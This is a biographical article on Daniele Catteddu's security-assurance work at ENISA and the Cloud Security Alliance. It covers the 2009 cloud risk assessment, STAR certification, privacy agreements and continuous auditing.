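# Daniele Catteddu: from ENISA's cloud security work to Chief Technology Officer of the Cloud Security Alliance

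## Who is Daniele Catteddu, and what is security assurance?

Daniele Catteddu is an Italian specialist in information security risk and the Chief Technology Officer of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). CSA is a non-profit membership body that publishes security guidance and runs voluntary assessment schemes for cloud computing and AI services. He joined CSA in 2011 from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, then called the European Network and Information Security Agency. At ENISA he co-edited a 2009 risk assessment of cloud computing.

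In both organisations he has worked on how outsiders can judge a provider they cannot inspect, such as a company that holds a business's data and rents it storage or software over the internet. In ENISA's 2009 press release, carried by PresseBox, Catteddu stressed that the agency had drawn its checklist of questions for cloud providers from an analysis of the risks to business customers. In 2026 he was still asking for proof, now from AI providers as well. *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level* (Catugal, 2026) quotes him as saying that CSA's certification routes for AI services would help companies move beyond "stated commitments to responsible AI" and offer "tangible evidence" of their controls.

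Security specialists call this kind of evidence "assurance". It gives a customer or regulator reason to believe a provider's claims about its security.

### Training and posts

Catteddu has a degree in business administration and economics from the University of Parma, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement of his first post there (2011). This management background fits his later work of assessing risks and setting requirements for other people's systems.

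The same announcement lists him as holding two qualifications from ISACA, an international association for people who audit and manage information systems. The Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) certificate covers running a security programme. ISACA's *What is covered on the CISM exam?* gives a third of the current exam's weight to building and managing that programme, 29% to handling incidents, 20% to risk management and 18% to governance. The Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) certificate is for people who check such programmes. ISACA's *What is covered on the CISA exam?* describes its subject as "audit, security and control", and ISACA tells its question writers to aim at candidates with three to five years' experience of auditing, controlling, monitoring and assessing IT and business systems. A speaker biography from his years as CTO, on the analyst firm KuppingerCole's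 site, lists only the CISM, so it is unclear whether he still holds the CISA.

His first known work was as an information security consultant to banks and financial firms. Webit's conference profile, *Daniele Catteddu*, describes "various advisory roles" in security and risk management. His biographies don't name the clients or give the years.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Information security consultant, banking and finance | Before ENISA; years not known |
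| Expert, ENISA | 2009 or earlier, to 2011 |
| Managing Director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, CSA | October 2011 to February 2016 |
| Chief Technology Officer, CSA | February 2016 to the present |

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) announced Catteddu's first appointment there on 10 October 2011. It announced his second, as its "first ever" CTO, on 23 February 2016 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2016). The CSA's *CSA Staff* page still listed him as CTO in August 2026.

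No good source gives the date he joined ENISA. An early KuppingerCole biography describes him as a risk management expert there and the 2009 cloud report as "recently published", so he joined in 2009 at the latest. ENISA called him an "ENISA Expert" in *Focus on Cloud Computing at 'European Security Round Table'*, a news item about a Brussels debate where he presented the agency's projects on government clouds and a common assurance framework.

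Most of these details come from his employers and from speaker pages, which often repeat one another. For example, the privacy association IAPP's biography, *Daniele Catteddu*, shares most of its wording with *Daniele Cattedu* from AFCEA, an association for defence communications. Such pages are reliable enough for a degree or a job title. But the Information Security Conference's *Daniele Catteddu* calls him one of Europe's "most influential voices" in cloud security, and a claim like that needs support from someone who is not promoting an event.

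### ENISA and the Cloud Security Alliance

ENISA is a public advisory body. Its *External Meeting Calendar* names the member states, the EU institutions and industry as its key stakeholders, and ENISA helps them mainly by providing expertise. ITU's profile *LIVERI Dimitra* describes the typical work of an officer who joined the agency in 2013. She was helping member states bring cloud computing into public procurement through guidelines and recommendations.

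In his last job at ENISA, Catteddu was responsible for helping member states implement the security obligations in a new EU telecommunications directive, according to CSA's 2011 announcement. EU legislators had written those obligations, and national governments had to put them into effect. ENISA could only help the governments work out how. Its recommendations on cloud computing had the authority of an official EU source, but providers had no legal duty to follow them.

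The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has no public authority. Jim Reavis, now its chief executive, launched it in 2009. It says its members include large cloud providers, AI companies, start-ups and the businesses that buy from them. Volunteers in working groups write much of its research, which anyone can read for free. CSA has used that research to build lists of security requirements and STAR, a programme that assesses providers against them and publishes the results. Providers take part voluntarily, either because customers ask for the evidence or because they hope the listing will win business. If a large customer makes a listing a condition of sale, the obligation comes from the contract.

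The companies that CSA's schemes assess can therefore also be CSA members. This gives CSA access to people who know how cloud services work, and it gives buyers a reason to examine how demanding the requirements are.

CSA is funded mainly by fees. ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance*, a compilation of the body's US tax filings, classes it with business leagues and chambers of commerce, a type of non-profit to which donations are not tax deductible. Its revenue grew from $1.52 million in 2011, when Catteddu arrived, to $9.37 million in 2023. In 2023, 89.9% of revenue came from "program services", the tax form's term for income from an organisation's own activities, and CSA reported no contributions.

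The Cloud Security Alliance's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2019 lists $2.19 million from membership, about 40% of that year's program revenue. Certificates in cloud security knowledge for individuals earned $1.24 million, member-sponsored events $1.20 million, and research publications $0.79 million. Research cost $1.43 million, nearly twice what it earned, while membership cost well under half of what it brought in. These figures suggest that members' dues were helping to pay for the free publications.

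A second source of money opened in 2026, when CSA launched the CSAI Foundation, a separate charity for AI security and safety that can accept tax-deductible donations and grants. In August 2026, CSA named its "Vanguard" members as the security companies Qualys, Zscaler and Rubrik and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

ENISA and CSA were working together before Catteddu moved from one to the other. In March 2010 they and ISACA hosted a conference on cloud security in Barcelona. The programme in the Cloud Security Alliance's *SecureCloud 2010* (2010) lists him, under ENISA's name, as moderator of the panel on an "emerging framework for assurance and certification".

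### How assurance works: a small firm chooses a provider

While at ENISA, Catteddu also helped to develop and test security practices for small and medium-sized businesses. Small firms have the greatest need for evidence gathered by others. For example, an accountancy practice with ten staff might want to keep its clients' payroll records on an online storage service, but it would have no security department, and no large provider would let it send someone to inspect its facilities.

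The practice starts with a risk. The service stores the files of thousands of customers on shared machines, and if the mechanism that separates those files fails, a stranger could open the payroll records. In 2009, Catteddu named this failure as one of the most important risks behind ENISA's checklist, along with lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a provider) and legal risks such as breaching data protection law.

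A control is a safeguard meant to reduce a risk, and a control objective is what the safeguard must achieve. Here the objective could be that no customer can reach another customer's data. The provider might meet it with two technical controls, a separate encryption key for each customer and an access check on every request. It might add an organisational control, a rule that engineers must test the separation between customers after each major software change.

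The practice can now turn the objective into a question for the provider. How do you keep our files apart from other customers' files, and how do you know that it works? If every customer words this differently, the provider's staff have to answer each one separately, and a customer with ten employees may wait a long time for a reply. With a shared list of questions, the provider can answer once for everyone, an advantage that ENISA pointed out in its 2009 release. CSA has such a questionnaire for cloud services, in which the provider explains how it implements each control on CSA's list.

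The evidence comes next. "Yes, we separate customer data" is weak evidence by itself. A description of how the provider manages its encryption keys is stronger, and recent test results are stronger still, especially if they include the failures and what the engineers did about them.

Somebody then has to check the evidence, and the three common forms of assurance differ mainly in who that is.

In a self-assessment, the provider answers the questions itself. This is quick and cheap, and the answers can give useful detail about a particular service, but no one independent checks them. Publication helps somewhat. CSA posts completed questionnaires in a public registry, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* explains, so customers and competitors can read them and challenge a false answer. However, they can only challenge what they can notice, and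 the accountants have no way to notice a missing access check.

In a certification, an accredited outside body audits the provider against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 27001, which requires an organisation to run a management system for information security. The organisation must assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep both under review. The practice gets a short document that is easy to verify, but it should check the scope, because the certificate may cover only one product or data centre and not the storage service.

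In an attestation, an independent auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report giving a professional opinion on them. The best-known example is SOC 2, a report on a service provider's controls against the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A "Type II" report covers both the design of the controls and how they worked over a period of months. It normally describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions found, so the accountants could check whether the auditor tested the separation of customers' data. But these reports are long, and providers often release them only under a confidentiality agreement.

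Providers tend to collect all three. The security vendor Skyhigh Security, for example, lists ISO/IEC 27001, a SOC 2 Type II report and a CSA self-assessment alongside approvals under several governments' schemes. For payroll data, the practice would do well to insist on a certificate or an auditor's report, and to read the self-assessment for details that a certificate leaves out. The provider normally chooses and pays the outside checker, which gives the checker an incentive to please the provider. Accreditation and professional rules exist partly to limit the effect of that incentive, but they do not remove it.

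Suppose the practice later buys an AI assistant that reads clients' invoices and drafts their accounts. One new risk is that the provider trains its model on the invoices and details from them appear in answers to other customers. The accountants can follow the same steps as before, but they need different evidence and a different control objective, such as that the provider does not train on customer data without consent. The matching standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for a system to manage the development and use of AI.

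The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* makes a distinction that such a buyer needs. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the management system exists, while an assessment against CSA's AI Controls Matrix, its list of control objectives for AI services, covers whether the provider has implemented additional AI and cloud security controls. The distinction is sound, although CSA is promoting its own scheme. A similar distinction applies to ISO/IEC 27001, since auditors work from samples and a provider with a well-run management system can still have one badly separated database.

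## What did he work on at ENISA?

Catteddu's main work at ENISA was a risk assessment of cloud computing, which he edited with his colleague Giles Hogben. ENISA published it in November 2009, when the cloud business was young. The market research firm IDC forecast worldwide sales of $17.4 billion for that year and $44.2 billion for 2013. Alongside the assessment, he and Hogben produced a list of questions for cloud providers. In 2011 Catteddu wrote a report on how governments should use the cloud.

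### The 2009 risk assessment

*Cloud Computing* (Catteddu and Hogben, 2009) drew on experts from industry, universities and government. The group included people from Google, Microsoft, IBM and British Telecom, from security companies such as Kaspersky and Symantec, and from the University of Bologna and the technology office of the UK's National Health Service. According to a notice in the report, its views are those of the editors and not necessarily those of the experts, so Catteddu and Hogben share responsibility for the result. The report doesn't show which of them wrote what.

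The analysis started from three imaginary customers. CleanFuture, a maker of solar equipment with 93 employees, moves its email, payroll and accounts to three cloud providers. XK-Ord sells live price data, so it loses money if its service slows during a surge in demand or an attack. EuropeanHealth, a government health service for 60 million people, monitors chronically ill patients at home and stores the readings in a cloud run by national governments. The editors published only the CleanFuture case in full, because small and medium-sized firms made up 99% of EU companies.

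For each incident that might befall such customers, the experts chose one of five levels of likelihood, from very low to very high, and one of five levels of impact on the customer's business. A matrix based on ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard for managing information security risk, then turned each pair of levels into a score. The matrix amounts to a simple sum, in which "very low" counts as 0 and "very high" as 4:

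risk score = likelihood + impact

Scores of 0 to 2 are low, 3 to 5 medium and 6 to 8 high. The table shows this calculation for six of the risks and compares the result with the editors' label.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Level on the scale | Editors' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of governance | Very high (4) | Very high (4) | 8 | High | High |
| Harm to reputation from another tenant | Low (1) | High (3) | 4 | Medium | Medium |
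| Lock-in | High (3) | Medium (2) | 5 | Medium | High |
| Seizure of data in legal proceedings | High (3) | Medium (2) | 5 | Medium | High |
| Break-in through the management interface | Medium (2) | Very high (4) | 6 | High | Medium |
| Incomplete deletion of data | Medium (2) | Very high (4) | 6 | High | Medium |

Lock-in scores 5, which is medium on the report's own scale, but the editors label it high and give no reason. The last three rows contain similar mismatches. A firm that used the labels to decide what to fix first would deal with lock-in before incomplete deletion, even though deletion has the higher score.

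Two more ratings are not based on a score. The experts felt unable to estimate how likely a provider was to close down a service or be bought by another company, but the editors still rated both risks as medium. They put the impact of a closure at very high, which contributes 4 points, so "medium" is correct only if a closure is unlikely or very unlikely, which the experts had declined to judge.

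### What could go wrong, and what the cloud does better

The report describes 35 risks. Seven are organisational, 13 technical and four legal. The other 11, such as natural disasters and the theft of equipment, are not specific to the cloud. The editors rated nine of the 35 as high and the rest as medium.

Loss of governance, the only risk to score 8, means the customer gives up control over matters that affect its security. For example, a provider may forbid customers to test its systems for weaknesses but not promise in its contract to test them itself, so the systems may go untested. The editors rated the impact as very high for customers who rent raw computing power but low for those who use finished software, for whom the total would be 5 instead of 8.

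Lock-in can turn a provider's financial trouble into a disaster for its customers. The editors compared this to a run on a bank. If customers lose confidence and all try to withdraw their data at once, but the provider limits how much can leave in a given time, those at the back of the queue may never get theirs.

Sharing hardware makes it hard to delete data completely. A delete command often leaves the data on the disk, and the provider cannot destroy a disk that also holds other customers' files. Sharing also creates a legal risk, because police who seize a server to investigate one customer may take the data of many others.

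One technical risk comes from the way cloud providers charge. If a customer pays for each request to its website, an attacker can send millions of requests and run up the bill. The editors called this "economic denial of service" and said it could bankrupt the customer in the worst case.

Their main conclusion was that concentrating data and computing power in the cloud is "both a friend and a foe" of security. A large store of data attracts attackers, because one break-in can expose many customers. But concentration also makes defence cheaper, because a large provider can spread the cost of guards, filters and specialist staff over all its customers. It can also keep copies of data at several sites and update thousands of similar machines quickly. The experts thought that thieves were less likely to steal equipment from a cloud provider than from a customer's own premises, but that a theft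 would do more harm.

For this reason, the editors advised customers to compare the cloud with what they would otherwise use. Keeping a spreadsheet on an office computer, for example, also carries risk, because somebody may email it to colleagues. For many risks, the editors noted whether the likelihood and impact were higher or lower than in traditional computing. They did not compare the overall risks, because they assumed that all the risks they had selected were higher in the cloud, but some of their entries contradict this. For example, they rated malicious scanning of a customer's systems as both less likely and less harmful in the cloud.

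### How reliable are the ratings?

The experts set the levels of likelihood and impact from their collective experience. They probably had little choice in 2009, when the cloud had a short history and providers had few reasons to publish their failures. But the likelihood levels are defined only in words, such as "possible" and "likely", without frequencies. Two experts could agree on "possible" while one meant an incident every year and the other meant one every 20 years. The published ratings also show only the group's final choice, so readers cannot see where its members disagreed.

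Some of those members had commercial interests. Google, Microsoft and IBM had reason to present the cloud as safe, and companies that sell security products had reason to stress its dangers. A mixed group offers some protection against either bias, though no one can say how much.

Adding the two levels gives a catastrophe that almost never happens a score of 4, the same as a trivial fault that happens all the time. This is a further problem because a company can tolerate the fault, but the catastrophe might close it down.

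Catteddu and Hogben wrote that the ratings applied to cloud technology in general and not to any particular provider, that the risks varied with the design of the service, and that customers still had to do their own assessments. "You can outsource responsibility but you can't outsource accountability," they wrote. They warned that a contract cannot transfer every risk to the provider, because compensation does not restore a ruined reputation or revive a bankrupt business.

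Given these weaknesses, the report is more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking.

### A standard list of questions

In the press release carried by PresseBox, Catteddu called the checklist "the most important result of our report". The checklist fills a large part of the risk assessment, and ENISA also published it separately on 20 November 2009 as *Cloud Computing Information Assurance Framework*.

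The framework was partly a response to customers' requests to audit providers, which were so numerous that they could overwhelm the providers' security staff. Catteddu and Hogben (2009), who also edited this document, pointed out that the audits were a security risk too, because each one gave more people access to the provider's systems and to sensitive details of how it protected them. The shared list would reduce the number of audits and help customers who lacked the expertise to write their own questions.

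The questions fall under ten headings, from staff vetting to the law that governs the data. Most adapt existing standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, and many correspond to risks in the assessment. A customer worried about isolation failure can ask whether the provider's testers try to break out of one customer's virtual machine into another's. A customer worried about lock-in can ask whether the provider has tested moving data to a competitor. If the provider relies on subcontractors, the customer can have the same questions put to them and to their own subcontractors.

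The framework also sets out which tasks fall to the customer and which to the provider. A customer that rents infrastructure normally has to install security updates on its own virtual machines, while a customer that uses finished software can leave this to the provider. Some customers had wrongly assumed that the provider handled everything.

The editors described the questions as a minimum. The main weakness is that providers answered in their own words, so two replies to the same question could be hard to compare. A more detailed framework, planned for 2010, was supposed to produce measurable results. According to Silicon Republic, Hogben later told a conference in Dublin that ENISA was working on one such project, a "common assurance maturity model" that would give businesses an objective way to compare providers.

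Independent evidence was also hard to get in 2009. Catteddu and Hogben included two gaps in assurance in their list of 53 vulnerabilities. Some providers could not offer customers any audit or certificate. Existing certification schemes had no cloud-specific controls, so an auditor was likely to miss weaknesses that only cloud systems have. In the CleanFuture case, all three providers comply with ISO/IEC 27001, but none reveals exactly what its certification covers, and the company chooses two of them on reputation.

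The editors did not treat certificates as proof of security, and said they had too little information to link certification to the number of vulnerabilities. But they put certification standards for the cloud at the top of their research recommendations. CSA later tried to fill this gap with its STAR programme.

### Reception

The trade press covered the report as soon as it appeared. Wilson (2009), in *ENISA Offers Security Recommendations For Cloud Services*, wrote that the 124-page report had taken nearly a year to produce. Help Net Security's *Cloud computing security benefits, risks and recommendations* called it the first independent, in-depth look at all the security and privacy issues of moving to the cloud. The editors had consulted earlier work by CSA, the Jericho Forum (a group of security specialists) and the research firm Gartner, so the report was not the first guidance on the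 subject.

The law firm Hogan Lovells singled out the questions for providers as "very helpful" in *European Network and Information Security Agency (ENISA) Issues Cloud Computing Guidance*. The security blog flyingpenguin praised the assessment as very thorough in *Cloud Security Assessment by ENISA*, but pointed out that a list of "ten of the most important" risks had only eight entries.

People also used the report. Conference slides from October 2011, hosted on the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité (2011), cite ENISA for both the benefits and the risks of the cloud. Years after publication, ENISA's *Risk Assessment* page still described it as one of the most downloaded papers on the agency's website. Downloads and citations suggest that many people read the report, but they don't measure how many companies chose a safer provider because of it.

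### Governmental clouds

The 2009 report had little to offer governments. Its questions were mainly for small and medium-sized firms, and its editors advised public bodies to keep all but their least sensitive data out of public clouds, even if a provider answered the questions well. Catteddu returned to government use of the cloud in ENISA's *Security and Resilience in Governmental Clouds*, published on 17 January 2011.

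It compares three kinds of cloud. Any organisation can subscribe to a public cloud. A private cloud is accessible only within a private network, and a community cloud serves a limited group, such as several government departments.

The core of the report is a decision model for senior managers. They start with the service they want to move, then choose a type of cloud based on its operational, legal and security requirements, the budget and the time available. ENISA's press release, *Governmental Cloud in the EU*, names Catteddu as the author and lists four services to which he applied the model: electronic healthcare, electronic administrative procedures, email and human resources applications. The analysis also used three scenarios: a healthcare authority moving to the cloud, a local administration doing the same, and a government building its own cloud.

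The report concluded that private and community clouds best suited public bodies that needed the most control over their data. Udo Helmbrecht, then ENISA's executive director, agreed that public clouds were the cheapest option and were very rarely out of service. But he wanted governments to use them only for applications that were neither sensitive nor critical, and to have a clear plan for leaving them.

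An important caveat was that a private or community cloud that does not reach a "critical mass" loses most of the security and resilience benefits of the cloud. This follows from the 2009 argument that large scale makes defence cheaper. A town council with a few servers in one building can call them a private cloud, but it still has no second site or specialist staff. The recommendation was for governments and EU institutions to investigate a shared EU governmental cloud, which would give public bodies both control and scale if it worked.

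The Register (2015) reported ENISA's finding that few member states were using governmental clouds and that only the UK and Spain had put a nationwide strategy into effect. Security and privacy concerns were the biggest obstacles. Catteddu was still working on the problem, now at CSA. In March 2015, CSA, ENISA and the Technical University of Darmstadt released a step-by-step guide for governments on buying and using cloud services securely. Dark Reading's *Cloud Security Alliance Announces Release of Security Framework for Governmental Clouds* (2015) quotes him as CSA's managing director for the region.

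### Telecoms law and the reporting of incidents

In his last job at ENISA, Catteddu helped member states apply the security duties in the EU's new telecoms rules, a task close to his cloud work. The rules required telecoms companies to report certain security breaches, which could include network failures, to the national authority. They did not cover cloud providers, even those whose failures affected just as many people.

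Catteddu and Hogben had noticed this gap in 2009 but were unsure how to close it. They asked the European Commission to study whether cloud providers should have to tell their customers about breaches. They also warned that a law might be difficult to enforce and could even make providers less open.

The 2011 report on governmental clouds went further and, according to ENISA, recommended that national cloud strategies bring providers into the reporting schemes set up under articles 4 and 13 of the new telecoms framework. After Catteddu left, an ENISA report on critical infrastructure similarly advised national authorities to work with cloud providers on reporting incidents. The only known account of his work on telecoms regulation itself is CSA's 2011 announcement of his appointment, which gives no details.

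### The 2012 revision

In December 2012, just over a year after Catteddu moved to CSA, ENISA issued a revised edition of *Cloud Computing* (2012), edited by Lionel Dupré and Thomas Haeberlen. They presented it as the result of a first round of review and found the most important risks "more or less unchanged".

Dupré and Haeberlen shortened the report. They reduced the 35 risks to 23, partly by merging some of them. For instance, they put the closure or sale of a provider under lock-in, and compliance problems under loss of governance. They moved the legal analysis to a separate document. They also left out the list of vulnerabilities, including the two entries on missing audits and unsuitable certification schemes, but kept the warning that a provider might refuse to let customers audit it.

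The new editors explained many of the comparisons with traditional computing, which had previously been one-word verdicts. They cited the 2011 earthquake in Japan, in which traditional systems often failed but no large data centre went down, to support the view that natural disasters were less likely to disrupt a cloud service. The experts in 2009 had thought an attack by a malicious insider less likely in the cloud, but the new editors rated it more likely, arguing that administrators at a cloud provider have more temptation and more opportunity. Both views are plausible, and the reversal shows how much such ratings depend on who makes them.

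The revision also changed two of the mismatched labels, raising incomplete deletion and break-ins through the management interface from medium to high to match their scores of 6. Lock-in kept its score of 5 and its "high" label. An attack on the software that runs customers' virtual machines also rose from medium to high, which created a new mismatch because its score was only 5. The list of top risks grew from eight to nine, but the note below it still referred to ten.

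ENISA addressed small businesses again in April 2015 with a guide that updated both the risk assessment and the framework of questions. ENISA combined more of the risks and asked fewer questions because small firms had little time to go into detail.

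## What did he build at the Cloud Security Alliance?

At CSA, Catteddu helped turn STAR from a public list of providers' self-assessments into a programme that also includes outside audits. He also worked on a standard way for providers to disclose how they handle personal data, and on a plan for automated checks between audits. CSA has only partly carried out that plan.

His first post, from October 2011, was Managing Director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He was responsible for carrying out CSA's strategy in Europe, which he presented at a London conference on the day CSA announced his appointment. In the announcement, Jim Reavis called Europe "a key area of focus" and pointed to Catteddu's experience encouraging companies and governments to adopt new security practices. Catteddu called cloud security "the next frontier" and said it urgently needed best practices. He was already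 on the steering committee of the Common Assurance Maturity Model, which Hogben had described in Dublin as an objective way to compare providers.

According to a biography published by AFCEA, he also led CSA's research agenda in Europe and managed its relations with European public institutions. CSA's *Press Releases* page records that, within two months of his arrival, CSA had contributed to the European Commission's cloud computing strategy. It is unclear how much of that contribution he wrote.

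### Did he co-found STAR?

CSA announced STAR on 4 August 2011, two months before it announced Catteddu's appointment. It said in a press release, carried in Dark Reading's *CSA Rolls Out Security Trust And Assurance Registry On Cloud Providers* (2011), that the registry would go online in the last quarter of the year. He could therefore have helped get it running, but CSA had already settled the basic design. He had worked with CSA at the Barcelona conference in 2010 and may have given informal advice, though there is no good evidence that he did.

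His title has also changed over the years. AFCEA's biography, from his time as managing director, calls him the "Director" of the "Open Certification Framework / STAR Programme". A later KuppingerCole biography calls him "co-founder and executive" of both. By October 2024, the speaker page for Singapore Technology Week listed him as "co-founder of the CSA STAR Program".

Catteddu has a much stronger claim to credit for the Open Certification Framework, the part of STAR that came after he joined. When CSA made him CTO in 2016, it called him "instrumental" in developing the framework. The Cloud Security Alliance (2019) also describes John DiMaria, who came to CSA from the British Standards Institution (BSI), as a "key innovator and co-author" of STAR's certification scheme. Catteddu can fairly be called a co-founder of the certification side of STAR, but not of the original registry.

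### How STAR works

STAR is based on the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), CSA's list of control objectives for cloud services. The matrix has 197 objectives in 17 subject areas, according to r0han's online study notes, *CSA STAR*.

A provider reports how it meets them by filling in the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire. The first version had just over 140 questions. A 2021 version had 261, according to the copy completed by the provider Alfasearch, *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2* (2021). The provider answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation before CSA publishes the answers in the STAR registry.

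The explanations vary in usefulness. Data Management, an Italian provider, was asked how it reviews whether its security controls are effective. It replied that independent bodies certify its security management and that it can supply the certificates and a list of controls on request. A customer learns from this that outside audits take place, but not how often the company reviews its controls or what it has found.

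CSA calls the published questionnaire Level 1 and an outside audit Level 2. It recommends Level 1 for low-risk services and Level 2 for medium- and high-risk ones. The table follows the current description in CSA's *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)*.

| Assessment | Who checks | What it uses | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (Level 1) | The provider itself | CCM questionnaire | One year |
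| STAR Certification (Level 2) | A certification body | ISO/IEC 27001 and the CCM | Three years |
| STAR Attestation (Level 2) | An accounting firm | SOC 2 and the CCM | One year |
| C-STAR, for the Chinese market (Level 2) | An outside assessor | A Chinese national standard, the CCM and 29 further controls | Three years |

A basic self-assessment is free. For Level 2, the provider pays CSA a fee that depends on how many employees the assessment covers. A CSA price list gives fees of €600 to €12,000 for a certification and $650 to $13,300 for an attestation. The fees fund the programme, so CSA earns more when more providers pass. This gives it a financial reason not to make the requirements too hard, but it also has a reason to protect the certificate's reputation.

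### The Open Certification Framework

In August 2012, CSA and BSI described the Open Certification Framework, which addressed the certification gap that Catteddu and Hogben had pointed out in 2009. It made the existing registry the first of three levels. At the second level, an approved certification body would audit the provider against both ISO/IEC 27001 and the CCM. The third level, based on continuous monitoring, was still under development.

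In the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Announces Open Security Framework for Cloud Providers* (2012), Catteddu said he wanted to "create a market of trusted cloud services". He argued that providers and customers would both benefit if one set of compliance work counted under many countries' rules. A 2012 survey cited in ITPro's *The long search for certifiably sane cloud security* showed demand for outside checks, with some 80% of security professionals wanting cloud providers to comply with requirements such as the payment card industry's security standard.

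CSA had expected to offer the certificate in the first half of 2013 and launched it that September. The auditor scored the maturity of the provider's processes in each of 11 areas, such as human resources and data governance. Depending on the scores, the provider received a bronze, silver or gold award, or none. However, the details went into an internal report, and the registry listed the company only as "STAR Certified". A customer who wanted to know about the weakest area had to ask the provider.

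At the launch, Catteddu said that customers wanted independent certification "especially in light of recent government revelations". He probably meant Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, which had begun in June. Certification only partly addressed that worry, because a provider with excellent controls may still have to hand over data if a government orders it to. In a note to the same announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance (2013) acknowledged that no certification could guarantee complete security.

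### Privacy Level Agreements

The CCM mainly covers security, but customers who store personal data also need to know whether a provider's practices let them comply with data protection law. CSA set up a working group on this in September 2012, with privacy specialists and representatives of data protection authorities. Catteddu said in CIO Insight's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches Privacy Initiative* (2012) that the group's goal was an "objective and comparable way" for providers and customers to communicate about the handling of personal data.

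The result was the Privacy Level Agreement, a voluntary standard outline for a provider's disclosures. The Cloud Security Alliance (2013) published the first version in February 2013. It covers where the provider keeps data and for how long, how it reports breaches, when it gives data to the police and what remedies customers have. A small firm could compare two providers' disclosures and see, for example, that only one promises help with moving data back.

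The working group then found that disclosure was not enough, because providers and customers still struggled to work out the minimum that EU law required. The Cloud Security Alliance (2015) therefore focused the second version, released in June 2015, on legal requirements. The third version covered the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and became the core of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Code of Conduct for GDPR Compliance* (2018).

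The code names the lawyer Paolo Balboni as the agreement's main author and credits Catteddu and his colleague Eleftherios Skoutaris with having "greatly contributed". Catteddu was also the initiative's spokesman. The working group called its text a "draft" code under the GDPR and warned that certification against it did not reduce anyone's duty to obey the law.

### Chief Technology Officer

In February 2016, Catteddu became responsible for CSA's worldwide technology strategy across its research, membership services, standards, education and products. His job also included identifying new technologies, policies and social trends that might affect its work. He told CSA that he wanted to help ensure technological progress was "in harmony with and in support of society".

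He had three plans for his first year. One was to create a Futures Advisory Committee. CSA created it, and KuppingerCole's biography lists him as its chair, but it is unclear what the committee has produced. Another was to identify trends in the security of connected devices, such as household appliances and industrial sensors, but his own contribution to that work is equally unclear. The third was to launch STAR Continuous, and much more is known about how that went.

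### Continuous auditing

A certificate describes a provider at the time of the audit. If an engineer accidentally opens a database to the internet a week later, the certificate may remain valid for years. In *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification*, Alain Pannetrat (2020) calls the time between audits a "blind spot" that worries customers such as banks and hospitals. He was a senior researcher at CSA, and his article explains how CSA hoped to remove this blind spot.

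The provider first passes an ordinary audit. It then lists its security objectives, decides how often to check each one (every four hours, for example) and chooses software to do the checking. The auditor confirms that the objectives cover enough of the system and that the software is trustworthy. From then on, the software sends its results to CSA. If the provider fails a check or stops reporting, and does not fix the problem in time, CSA removes it from the public list. CSA would not publish the details of a failure, because attackers could use them.

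CSA tested the idea in EU-SEC, an EU-funded research project on cloud certification. Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German research institute that coordinated it, gives its size as nine partners and about three million euros. The partners tried continuous certification with a large Spanish financial institution, which Pannetrat names as LaCaixa, and he considered the trial a success. They also developed a way for certification schemes to recognise each other's results, which could spare providers from proving the same thing several times. Catteddu's known role was fairly small. Knoblauch's white paper for the project, *Continuous auditing certification*, lists him and Pannetrat as reviewers.

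The hard part is turning a control objective into something software can measure. Pannetrat gives the example of a requirement to have and regularly test a plan for keeping a service running after a disaster. Software cannot easily judge such a plan, but it can count how many times a month the provider successfully restores data from a backup. In 2020, the industry had no agreed list of such measurements, and CSA was asking for volunteers to write one.

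This may be why progress was slow. CSA had promised a level based on continuous monitoring in 2012, and Catteddu had hoped to launch STAR Continuous within a year of becoming CTO. It launched in March 2019, but the first release only let providers update their self-assessments every month, still with no independent check.

In April 2021, CSA was recruiting a group to advise on the basic scope and structure of Level 3 (*CSA STAR Level 3 Focus Group Charter*, 2021). That September, CSA presented Level 3 as the most rigorous part of the programme in *The Evolution of STAR* (2021). CSA's current description of STAR has only two levels. A continuously updated registry remains a goal, which CSA calls its "north star" in a later article about software that scores self-assessments. It is unclear whether any provider ever earned a Level 3 certificate.

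### Standards and publications

AFCEA's biography describes Catteddu as a member of CSA's International Standardization Council. According to the Information Security Conference, he now chairs the council and represents Italy on ISO committees for cloud computing and information security. This work matters to STAR because STAR's main certificate depends on an ISO standard. His biographies do not identify the standards he has worked on or the changes he proposed.

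He also lectures at Maastricht University and the University of Milan. According to the Singapore biography, his papers have "over thousand academic mentions", but it does not list them. The ENISA risk assessment may account for many of these. The documents he contributed to at CSA, such as the privacy code, are mainly guidance for companies, so academic citations are a poor measure of their influence.

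### How much is a STAR listing worth?

Few providers took part at first. In November 2011, CSA announced that Google, Microsoft, Verizon, Intel and McAfee planned to submit reports. Three months later, the registry had only three providers, including just one of those five, Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *Amazon Registers AWS with CSA STAR* (2012). It had about a dozen by the time Amazon joined that summer.

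The Cloud Security Alliance reported over 30 entries in its STAR registry in July 2013 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2013) and 1,000 in 2020 (*CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Significant Milestone*, 2020). By mid-2026, it was advertising more than 2,500.

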